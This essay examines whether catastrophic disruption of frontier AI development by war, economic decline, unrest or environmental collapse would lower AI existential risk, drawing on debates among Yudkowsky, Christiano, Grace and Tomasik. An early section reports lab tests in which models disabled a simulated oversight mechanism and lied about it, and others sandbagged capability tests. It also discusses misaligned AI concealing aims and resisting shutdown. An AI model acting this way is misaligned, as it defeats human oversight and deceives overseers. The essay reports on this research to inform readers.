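# Catastrophic disruption of AI development: whether war, economic decline, unrest or environmental collapse would make AI safer

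## What frontier AI development depends on, and what could disrupt it

A disruption of AI development is a slowdown or halt in work on the most capable AI systems that results from war, economic decline, unrest or environmental damage, not from a decision to make AI safer. Researchers who regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival disagree about whether a disruption would reduce that threat. The question is hard, and it is also uncomfortable because the events that could stop AI development would kill or impoverish a great many people even if they made AI safer.

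Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. General-purpose systems can write text and code, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas most older AI programs did one job each.

### How companies build frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection between units, and training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm changes the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.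 Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. After release, the model still uses chips every time somebody gives it a task.

Compute is the amount of computation available for training, testing and running AI systems. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a single frontier training run cost about $500 million, and expected that figure to reach $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, so a chip shortage would hold back experiments as well as finished products.

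### Why some researchers fear it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The basic argument for linking it to AI starts with how neural networks are trained. Developers reward behaviour rather than writing in goals by hand, so they get whatever internal tendencies happened to produce the rewarded behaviour. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than they are.

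Training can fail because the reward is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Training can also fail when the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

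Misalignment is harmless when an agent goes to the wrong spot in a game, but it could be dangerous in systems that can plan over long periods, recognise when they are being tested, and outperform people at most tasks. Shutdown or retraining would keep such a system from achieving almost any goal it had, so a misaligned one would have a reason to conceal its aims and resist correction, and people might be unable to regain control. Laboratory tests have produced crude versions of these behaviours. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would bring restrictions.

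Those set-ups were contrived, and Bengio and colleagues concluded, from evidence up to December 2025, that no system then had the abilities to escape human control permanently. They argue that a system would need the capability to do so, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about the odds. Some regard extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Competition can create the opportunity, because companies or states in a race have a motive to reduce caution and give AI systems wide access before the safeguards are ready. A separate danger, which doesn't require misalignment, is that people will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

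### The inputs, and the shocks that threaten them

Frontier AI needs chips, electricity and water, money, skilled people, and the consent of governments and the public.

Of the inputs to frontier AI, chips come from the fewest places. *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on the supply chain, traces every leading-edge chip to machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, which builds about forty of them a year, mainly for three customers. One company, TSMC, makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, overwhelmingly in Taiwan. Atradius, a credit insurer, also counts the American chip designer Nvidia among the few companies AI hardware depends on, and lists tariffs, export controls and transport bottlenecks among the things that could disrupt the supply chain.

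According to the research group Epoch AI, an AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and special packaging to join the parts, as well as logic. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If some logic factories stopped, AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers for the remaining supply. They have no such reserve in memory. Epoch AI found that all three major suppliers were effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. A war or blockade around Taiwan is the greatest threat to the chip supply, but fighting in Korea would do similar damage because two Korean firms supply most of the memory.

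Chips, data centres and chip factories are slow to replace. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy and receive tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build a cutting-edge chip factory from scratch.

The largest planned data centres need more than a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and many use water for cooling. Supply is already tight. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the projects due in 2026 could be late, although new capacity hit a record the year before. Drought, extreme heat or damage to the grid could disrupt the supply of electricity and water further.

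AI developers raise money from lenders and shareholders who expect a return. Epoch AI expects these investors to fund growth in roughly tenfold steps, waiting to see what the resulting products earn before funding the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step therefore depends on investors' confidence at the time. A recession or a crash in technology shares could cancel the next step, though most of the chips already running would stay on.

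Skilled people matter because much of the knowledge is practical, such as how to keep a chip factory's output free of defects or how to keep a training run going across many thousands of processors. Conscription, flight, closed borders or mass death would break up the teams that have this knowledge.

AI development also depends on governments for building permits, grid connections and export licences, and voters can press governments to stop granting them. Axios reported that Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for data centre moratoriums in American states in a single month early in 2026, as communities grew restless over power prices. Public anger could disrupt AI development if it became strong enough to turn such proposals into law.

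### Slowdown, setback and collapse

Disruptions vary widely in size. Some would cause a slowdown, in which AI progress continues at a lower rate. For example, if banks stopped lending for new data centres during a financial crisis, AI companies would keep their existing chips but lay off some researchers and train more modest successors to their current models. The models of 2030 would then resemble what people had expected for 2028.

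In a setback, technology falls back by decades or more. For example, a war between major powers could destroy the chip factories of East Asia and the European and American suppliers that could re-equip them. Governments and farms would survive across much of the world, but the best new computers would be like those of the 1990s.

In a collapse, institutions and industry fail across most of the world. For example, smoke from a nuclear war could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years, leaving the survivors to live by small-scale farming and salvage. If their descendants industrialise again, they may begin a rerun, a second attempt at developing advanced AI.

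The essay *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats the aftermath of a disaster as movement between levels of technology. A civilisation in the "time of perils", when it has the means to destroy itself, can fall to an industrial level, a preindustrial one, or a short-term struggle for survival. These levels provide a rough way to grade disruptions. A slowdown involves no fall on this scale, a setback ends somewhere around the industrial level, and a collapse goes lower. The kind of shock does not determine how severe the disruption is, since a war could cause any of the three.

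### How a disruption differs from a deliberate pause

A deliberate pause is a halt or limit on AI development that people adopt by agreement or law to reduce risk. Its designers can try to time it for when caution matters most, apply it to every leading developer, exempt safety research, and decide what must happen before work resumes. Nobody chooses the timing or scope of a disruption, or what is done with the time. The shock may come years too early to matter or just after a dangerous system exists, and it may badly damage one country's laboratories while sparing its rival's.

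In August 2026 there was a lull of a few weeks at the AI frontier that looked more like a deliberate slowdown than a disruption. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) likened it to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. A disruption comes with no such ban on overtaking. Siegler noted that there was no formal agreement behind the lull, though the White House planned to vet new models and other AI leaders had endorsed a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

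Whether a borderline case counts as a disruption depends on the motive behind it. If a state bans new data centres to hold down electricity bills, the ban counts as a disruption because it slows AI without being meant to make it safer.

Some shocks, such as a volcanic eruption or a war over territory, would come from outside AI. AI could help cause others. Mass job losses could lead to unrest, a state that feared falling permanently behind could attack its rival's data centres, and overinvestment in AI could cause a crash that cuts off its funding. An eruption is as likely to come at a harmless stage of AI development as at a dangerous one, but shocks that AI provokes become more likely as AI becomes more capable, so they would tend to come late, when dangerous systems are close or already running. People who blame AI for their troubles will also target it, whereas an eruption damages whatever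 is in reach.

### How capable AI is in late 2026

The effect of a shock depends so much on when it falls that the current state of AI matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each task takes them. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the professionals took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, however fast the model itself works. A model with a five-hour horizon will probably succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours.

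Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. The estimate for the newer model was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

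In November METR released a harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on it. Exponential gains continue on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models' judgement lags. When AI models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Even so, the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

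AI also speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal company data. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar but uneven effect at that company.

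Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that everyday work inside the companies looks far less impressive. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Both observations can be true, because Naam's is about how long a messy task AI can finish alone, while METR's is about how fast a company moves with AI's help. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a year lost to disruption now would hold back about twice as much progress as a year lost in 2024, and highly capable models would already be in use.

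### The main views

Some argue that disruption makes AI safer because it gives researchers and governments more time to reduce transition risk, the chance of existential catastrophe during the transition from today's AI to AI far more capable than people. Others argue that disruption makes AI more dangerous because fear and poverty weaken safety work and intensify races to develop AI, and because a pause leaves an overhang of unused chips, methods or money that allows a sudden jump in capabilities when development resumes. A third view is that economic growth and AI progress lower the total danger, because background risk, the existential risk from causes other than AI, accumulates every year, and a richer world with better AI can reduce it more.

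Much of the disagreement is about facts that are hard to establish: how many years each kind of shock would set AI back, whether safety research would shrink faster than the rest of the field in a crisis, and whether a civilisation that had rebuilt itself would handle AI development any better the second time. The disagreement is also partly ethical, because even if a disaster reduced the risk from AI, people would still disagree about how to weigh certain deaths now against an uncertain change in the odds for everyone who might live later.

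## The case that disruption makes AI safer

The view that disruption would make AI safer goes back to a time when the AI industry was far smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, raised the idea on the online forum LessWrong in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013). "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, meaning highly capable AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Yudkowsky had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the best things there is, and he still generally thought so. But AI seemed to be an exception, and he wondered whether the economic stagnation of those years was actually good news.

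### Research that takes time and research that takes money

The argument starts from the difference between serial and parallel research. In parallel research, many teams can work on separate pieces at once and combine the results. Adding people doesn't speed up serial research much, because each step depends on the one before. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two examples of serial research from the alignment researcher Nate Soares: Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Both seem to have needed somebody to think for years in a row.

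Yudkowsky thought that building a friendly AI was mostly a serial problem, in which each step depends on the one before. Somebody had to work out how an AI could rewrite itself many times without its goals changing, and perhaps also how to give it the right goals. He thought an unfriendly AI could be built without such a theory, because many teams can contribute parts until the assembled system works, and computing power can make up for poor understanding. Economic growth pays for more teams and more computers, so faster growth brings dangerous AI closer, while the theory still takes about as long. Yudkowsky wished for a world where the deadline fell in 2055 instead of 2035.

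He expected people to reply that growth also pays for safety research and produces more geniuses to do it. He answered that growth does the same for the rest of the AI field, which can make better use of the money and the geniuses. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to speed up the economy. He didn't propose slowing it on purpose, which he thought would be risky and have little effect.

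In the comments he suggested a cleaner thought experiment. Suppose the century up to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world reached the same level of development in 2003. Would that world be better or worse placed to build friendly AI? This isolates the effect of pace, because people in both worlds are equally rich. Most disruptions would make people poorer as well as slow development, so the thought experiment covers only part of their effect.

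### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous AI system costs $100 billion to develop, and companies spend $10 billion a year on it. Making it safe takes four insights that must come one after another, and each takes three years however many people work on it. Now suppose a disruption halves all spending. In the last row of the table, safety research instead requires $12 billion worth of experiments, on which funders were spending $1 billion a year before the cut.

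| | Dangerous AI ready | Safety work ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full spending | Year 10 | Year 12 | Safety is two years late |
| Half spending, time limits safety work | Year 20 | Year 12 | Safety is eight years early |
| Half spending, money limits safety work | Year 20 | Year 24 | Safety is four years late |

The same cut prevents a catastrophe in one case and makes things worse in the other. Even in the favourable case, spending would have to stay halved for more than four years for the theorists to finish first. Two years at half spending would delay the companies by only one year, so they would finish in year 11, still ahead of the theorists. The amount of safety work left also matters. If the theory needed 8 years, it would be ready in time without any slump, and if it needed 30, even permanently halved spending wouldn't delay the companies enough.

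### Does growth make research more parallel?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky that, even granting his other assumptions, he had the effect of growth backwards. She argued that if the population stays the same, growth mostly lets each researcher get more done in a career, rather than putting many more researchers to work at once. One person who already understands the work can then continue it, instead of passing it on to several others who each start out ignorant. On her account, growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because a researcher with a self-driving car, for example, has more hours to think.

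This is a good reply if growth means a general rise in productivity, but it fits an AI boom less well. When investors invest heavily in a single field, companies hire more people and buy more chips, which is the parallel effort that worried Yudkowsky. A crash would undo much of that effort. Grace also acknowledged that growth would work against safety if it sped up other things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare.

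In the discussion under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a commenter called owencb made another objection to the distinction between serial and parallel work. owencb argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people contribute to naturally serial work, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly this way. If so, extra safety researchers are only slightly less useful than they would be if the work were parallel, and Yudkowsky's asymmetry is small.

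### The odds, and Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading alignment researcher, thought the argument depended on too many claims at once. He counted five:

- The future depends mainly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
- This will happen soon, and relevant work has begun.
- The outcome turns on having a theory of stable goals.
- That theory is hard mainly because the work is serial.
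- A small boost to the economy now makes AI work noticeably more parallel.

Christiano gave each of these at most an even chance of being true, and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. He guessed that even if the whole story were true, a year in which the economy was 1% more productive would make the future only 0.002% worse. After he allowed for how unlikely the story was, his estimate fell to 0.00002%.

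Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event, even a moon landing, look improbable by breaking it into enough steps. He dropped the claim about timing as unnecessary, merged the two about theory, and gave rough odds for the remaining three. He put 5:1 or 10:1 on the future depending mainly on the kind of AI people build, 2:1 to 4:1 on friendly AI involving problems of insight that are harder to split up than the work on unfriendly AI, and 10:1 or better on present growth making a difference to AI work. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 50% to 66%. Yudkowsky thought the case for safety work being *easier* to split up was weaker still, so the remaining 34% to 50% isn't the chance that growth helps.

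All these numbers are guesses. Christiano's more important objection was that growth has many effects besides making research parallel. It speeds up most things people are trying to do, such as educating their children and improving how they govern themselves. It speeds up accidents and conflicts less, because people generally aren't trying to have more of them. A richer society would therefore be better educated and better at reasoning together when it reached advanced AI. Its people would be more likely to wait before switching on a risky system and to notice if their approach was flawed. Wars and other emergencies would have the opposite effect on their decisions.

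Yudkowsky didn't see how growth would lead to a wiser decision. He argued that people would face the decision at the same stage of scientific development, but faster growth would give them fewer years to think about it. He suspected that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about "foom", his word for a sudden jump in which one AI project improves itself far beyond everything else. Christiano thought such a jump unlikely, and expected education and good judgement to help even if it happened.

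Much of the disagreement seems to be about how suddenly AI will advance. If one project can leap ahead and the outcome depends on whether safety theory is ready, years of thought matter more than good government. If the change is gradual and involves many companies and states, the quality of their decisions matters more. Progress since 2013 has been spread across several companies and many successive models, which fits Christiano's picture. But AI has begun to speed up its own development, so a sudden jump remains possible.

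### Starting from behind

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, reached Yudkowsky's conclusion with an argument that relied less on serial work. He thought friendly AI was harder to build than unfriendly AI and received less effort. For illustration, he supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets 1 a year. In a stagnant economy, unfriendly AI would be 100 years away. If the economy and both kinds of work grew by 5% a year, it would be only about 35 years away.

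On these figures, slower growth isn't enough to get the safety work finished, because researchers will have done 100 of the 2,000 units when the deadline arrives, whether that takes 35 years or 100. But slower growth does allow more time for something else to change the ratio. Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy.

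Suppose safety work grows by 10% a year even in a stagnant economy. Researchers would then finish all 2,000 units after about 56 years, well before the 100-year deadline but much too late for the 35-year one. Economic growth might also help the safety movement grow. But if 5% economic growth raised the movement's growth to 15%, researchers would still have done only a little over half of the work by the 35-year deadline. To finish in time, the movement would have to grow by about 17% a year.

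The commenter owencb called the movement's rapid growth the strongest argument that economic growth might be bad. He expected economic growth to speed the movement up, though probably less than proportionally. But he also thought richer societies usually spend a larger share of their money on work that is a luxury in the short term. Safety research is a luxury in this sense, while AI that earns money is not. If that is right, a recession would cut safety work more than it cut AI development, and Wei Dai's ratio would get worse during the delay.

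### What a few years could buy

Grace (2022) returned to the subject nine years later in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She mainly asked whether people should slow AI on purpose, but her definition of slowing included a general fall in AI funding, which a recession could cause without anyone intending it.

Grace argued that even a couple of years' delay would help a lot. Safety research and policy work would continue. Relations between countries change often, so each year there is some chance that countries that couldn't cooperate will become able to. Public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread, so one year might be long enough for people to decide they want a longer delay. These benefits don't depend on alignment being a serial problem, so this case is stronger than the one from 2013.

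She also thought that slowing AI down doesn't take much skill. It takes far less understanding to stop a car from working than to make it run well, and badly informed regulators slow things down all the time. A shock that nobody aimed at AI could also slow it down. She didn't think the economic forces behind technology were irresistible either. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year in America alone.

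Grace also listed reasons why speed might be safer. If developers build what they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, with fewer surprises and less chance for one group to get far ahead. Holding back now might lead to faster progress later. And safety research may work better on more advanced systems, so if only a limited amount of delay is possible, it would be wasteful to use it early. She thought each of these could go either way, and tentatively favoured slowing down.

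The benefits she describes depend on people having time to think about AI. The public and governments would be thinking about it during a deliberate slowdown, but during a famine or a banking crisis they would mostly be thinking about something else, so fewer people would use the delay to change their minds about AI.

### Why growth is slow

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought that whether slower growth makes AI safer had no general answer. Kawoomba pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any side effect could outweigh the effect of growth. For example, a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is a small part of the economy. Another reader, roystgnr, added that nobody can change growth while holding everything else equal, because growth sums up nearly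 all human activity.

This is the strongest objection to using the 2013 argument as a case for disruption in general. The argument holds only if the shock takes money and computers away from AI developers while leaving safety researchers able to work. A long investment slump might do that. A war that led governments to spend heavily on AI would do the opposite, even if everyone else became poorer.

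Yudkowsky was much surer about hardware than about the economy as a whole. He said a world where computer chips improved by only 4% or 5% a year would have a much better chance of survival, because developers would have weaker machines and would have to rely on better algorithms. On that view, damage to chip production would improve those chances more than an equally costly recession that didn't affect it.

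### Does the argument fit AI research in 2026?

Yudkowsky was thinking of a theory that a few people might work out with little equipment. But much alignment research now consists of experiments on AI models, and AI does some of this research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Each test took about half an hour on one chip. The study also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4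 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

Even so, this alignment research relies on an advanced model, and many workers can do it at once. Nobody could have done it this way if a shock had stopped AI progress a few years earlier, before the model existed. But a slowdown now that prevented companies from training successors, while leaving their present chips running, would let researchers keep using the models they have. To some extent, they could also use less computing power by taking more time. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes AI auditors trying to bring out a known misbehaviour. When the audits ran in successive waves, with an AI reviewer suggesting new ideas between them, reaching an 80% chance of success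 took 2.2 times less compute than when the audits ran independently. This result covers only one behaviour, but it shows that working in sequence can reduce the compute needed.

The harder parts of alignment may still be limited by time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a set of experiments implies about a much more capable system is a fuzzy one that people often do badly. Developers working on capabilities can usually measure a model, adjust the training and measure again. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. Training AI agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least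 likely to catch. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent judges.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also identifies human judgement as the bottleneck, because people must turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which of them matter. He thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. Soares had already argued, in *A note about differential technological development*, that people who advance AI capabilities to get some alignment work done are using up the scarce serial time for the sake of parallel work that was never the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's asymmetry therefore still holds for part of the field, though for a different reason than the one he gave in 2013.

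The other half of his argument, that money and computers limit dangerous AI, may be getting weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the pace of research is limited by either the supply of inputs or the difficulty of dividing and coordinating the work, whichever is tighter. Inputs have usually been the tighter limit. If AI agents become extremely numerous, coordination could become the tighter one, and a company that lost a fifth of its chips might then slow down by much less than a fifth.

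The value of a delay also depends more on when it comes than it did in Yudkowsky's version, where any extra year of thinking was about as good as another. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), worried that AI might learn to do science in general, including alignment, too late in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. By then researchers would have lost much of the time they needed. A slowdown would help most if it came after AI had become useful for alignment research but before it had become too capable to control. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI can already help with faults that researchers can measure, but it doesn't show whether AI can help with the fuzzy problems yet.

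## The case that disruption makes AI more dangerous

Delaying advanced AI helps only if people use the extra years well, and people who have just been through a disaster may not. A government that has survived a war or a famine may trust its neighbours less and want powerful AI sooner. On this view, a disruption might well delay AI, but the people who then built it would be more frightened and hostile, and the harm from that would outweigh the benefit of the delay.

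Brian Tomasik's essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) gives the fullest version of the argument. Tomasik mainly wants to prevent suffering in the far future, but most of the argument also matters to someone who simply wants humanity to survive.

### From catastrophe to race

Tomasik points out that most catastrophes would leave survivors. A 2008 survey he cites gave median estimates of a 30% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a million people and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. What the survivors do could therefore matter more in the long run than the immediate damage.

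He expects the disorder to make war more likely. Countries at war spend public money on new technology, take risks to get it before the enemy does, and find it hard to cooperate. If the technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, each side would rush to finish any version that worked, even if it might have waited for a safer one in peacetime.

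Tomasik assumes that governments would control AI development, because armed forces wouldn't leave something so important to private companies. In a companion essay, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he adds that hostile governments would be more willing to use AI as a weapon and to skimp on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that rival teams would also stop sharing knowledge about how to control AI. Tomasik replied that they would stop sharing knowledge about how to make it more capable too, so secrecy might slow the race as well as make it less safe.

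A disaster could make AI more dangerous even if it delayed AI, because it could make a race more likely. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that careful development carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and a race carries 20%. If the chance of a race is 50%, the overall risk is 15%. A disaster that raised that chance to 80% would raise the overall risk to 18%. The delay would then have to cut the risk by more than a sixth for the disaster to make AI safer on balance. Someone can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Grace said about the value of time and still think that disruption makes AI more dangerous.

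Tomasik also has a more general reason to fear catastrophe. He thinks today's world is remarkably humane by historical standards, and that a disaster big enough to remake society would be a "roll of the dice". The result could be better than the present or a lot worse, for example a technologically advanced dictatorship. He allows that a society may need to be fairly peaceful to reach advanced technology, in which case the survivors' descendants might end up with institutions much like today's.

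The world has become less peaceful since he wrote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 33 armed conflicts involving states in 2013 and 61 in 2024, according to the Economics Observatory. This makes the unknown conditions after a catastrophe look slightly less bad by comparison. But relations between the few states that can build frontier AI matter more here than the total number of wars, and a catastrophe would put the peace between great powers at risk. The political scientist Daniel Drezner noted in early 2025 that no two great powers had fought each other since 1945.

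In a note added in 2015, Tomasik said he had become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes was good by his suffering-focused values, because some catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, might cause extinction after all. His doubt was about how to value the outcome, so it doesn't affect the argument that a catastrophe could lead to an AI race.

### Do hard times lead to war?

Researchers disagree about the first of those steps. One theory is that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract people who are angry about the economy. *Economic slowdowns and international conflict* (Jung, 2024) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that a state was more likely to start a military conflict when its growth slowed. When an autocracy attacked a democracy during a slowdown, it tended to pick a junior trading partner that was unlikely to retaliate strongly.

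*Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Boehmer, 2010) found that several years of growth raised the risk of violent conflict between states from 1875 to 1999, while slowdowns did not. Boehmer argues that growth makes leaders more determined, so they respond to threats and escalate. *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War* (Boehmer and Sacko, 2023) also found that growth made war more likely, while trade and democracy made it less likely.

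Both sides could be right, because Jung looked at who starts a conflict and Boehmer looked at whether a conflict turns deadly. A slump might tempt a leader into a show of force against a weak neighbour but leave the country less ready for a long war against a strong one. If so, a recession is less likely to cause the kind of war between major powers that Tomasik fears. The result on trade is more worrying, because a disruption that split the world into hostile trading blocs would remove one of the things that discourage states from fighting.

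Expectations may matter as much as current growth. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which players repeatedly chose whether to challenge a rival or leave things as they were. Players fought most when their economic prospects were getting worse and least when their prospects were improving. The players had far less at stake than a government does, but a state that expects to fall behind permanently could reason the same way.

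A setback might be more dangerous than a slump because it could push today's rich countries down to a middle level of development. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, found that states at that level were the most likely to start and join military conflicts between 1870 and 1992. Most states in the data were becoming more developed, though, and a country that has fallen from a higher level may behave differently.

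There is more research on environmental shocks, mostly about violence within poorer countries. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) combined 47 studies of conflict between groups, including riots and civil wars. They found that conflict rose by about 5% when temperatures were one standard deviation above normal, which is unusually hot but not extreme. Their 2013 estimate was twice as large. In Africa, heat had a much smaller effect in countries with higher incomes.

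Bad harvests may cause less conflict than one would expect. The World Bank's *Do local economic conditions influence the risk of internal conflicts?* describes an analysis of 64 studies in which good years for farmers reduced local conflict, but bad years didn't raise it by the same amount. The analysis also found that researchers' expectations had distorted the results they reported, which is a reason to be careful with any single study in this field, including those that support Tomasik.

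*Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) studied 21 armed conflicts that were already under way when a climate-related disaster struck. Six escalated, seven died down and eight didn't change. Conflicts tended to escalate when the disaster shifted the balance of power and one side, usually the rebels, took advantage, and to die down when the disaster weakened one side and the other couldn't exploit that weakness. If states behave similarly, a shock that crippled one country's AI industry and spared its rival's would be more dangerous than one that hurt both.

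Overall, the evidence that ordinary recessions and droughts cause war is weak. We can infer much less from it about catastrophes, because few shocks in the last 150 years have been nearly as large as a nuclear war or a global famine. Averages can also obscure the rare cases that matter most. Most slumps don't lead to a world war, but Germany's economic ruin between the wars helped bring the Nazis to power.

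### Hardship and tolerance

Even without causing a war, a disaster could make AI more dangerous by making people less willing to compromise with foreigners. In the best-known argument of this kind, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2005) holds that societies become more tolerant, fair and democratic when most people feel they are getting ahead, and less so when they stagnate. People compare their incomes both with their own past incomes and with their neighbours' incomes. If they are clearly better off than their parents were, they care less about doing better than their neighbours.

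Friedman found that hostility to immigrants in the United States followed this pattern. It was strong in the stagnant 1880s and 1890s, gave way to a more welcoming attitude after 1900, and returned with the discriminatory quotas of the 1920s. But he was comparing how people live with how they lived ten or fifteen years, or a generation, earlier, and he said his argument didn't apply to ordinary business cycles. He also called the Great Depression the outstanding exception, because Americans became more generous and tolerant during it. This makes his thesis harder to apply to disruptions, since the Depression is the closest thing to one in the American record.

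The writer Will Wilkinson called *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* "magnificent and flawed" in a review, and objected that Friedman's idea of moral progress was too close to support for the American welfare state. Davis and Knauss (2013), in *The moral consequences of economic growth*, tested Friedman's thesis using survey answers from 84 countries on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Support didn't depend on how fast the economy was growing, but it was higher when growth had recently sped up. If that result holds, people would become less generous when growth fell and might recover once they got used to the lower rate. But the question measures support for welfare, and someone can favour generous pensions while distrusting foreigners.

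*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) studies the belief that one group's gains tend to come at another's expense, which is closer to the attitude that drives a race. Across 72 countries, people thought in less zero-sum terms if their country's economy grew faster during the first 20 years of their lives. Among 20,400 Americans, zero-sum thinkers wanted tighter limits on immigration, which fits Friedman's account, but they also wanted more redistribution to the poor, which doesn't fit it well.

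If economic growth during childhood has a lasting effect on how people think, a short recession now would hardly change the thinking of the officials who will make decisions about AI in the next few years. A setback lasting decades could matter a great deal, because the people in charge when AI development recovered would have grown up during it.

Politics can change quickly after a financial crisis. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, in *Going to extremes* (2016), found that far-right parties increased their vote share by 30% on average after such crises, but saw no similar change after normal recessions or after severe shocks that weren't financial. They also found that most of the political effects faded within ten years, according to the economist Jérémie Cohen-Setton. So a crash in AI shares that also brought down banks might produce more nationalist governments for several years, while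 one that only hurt shareholders might not.

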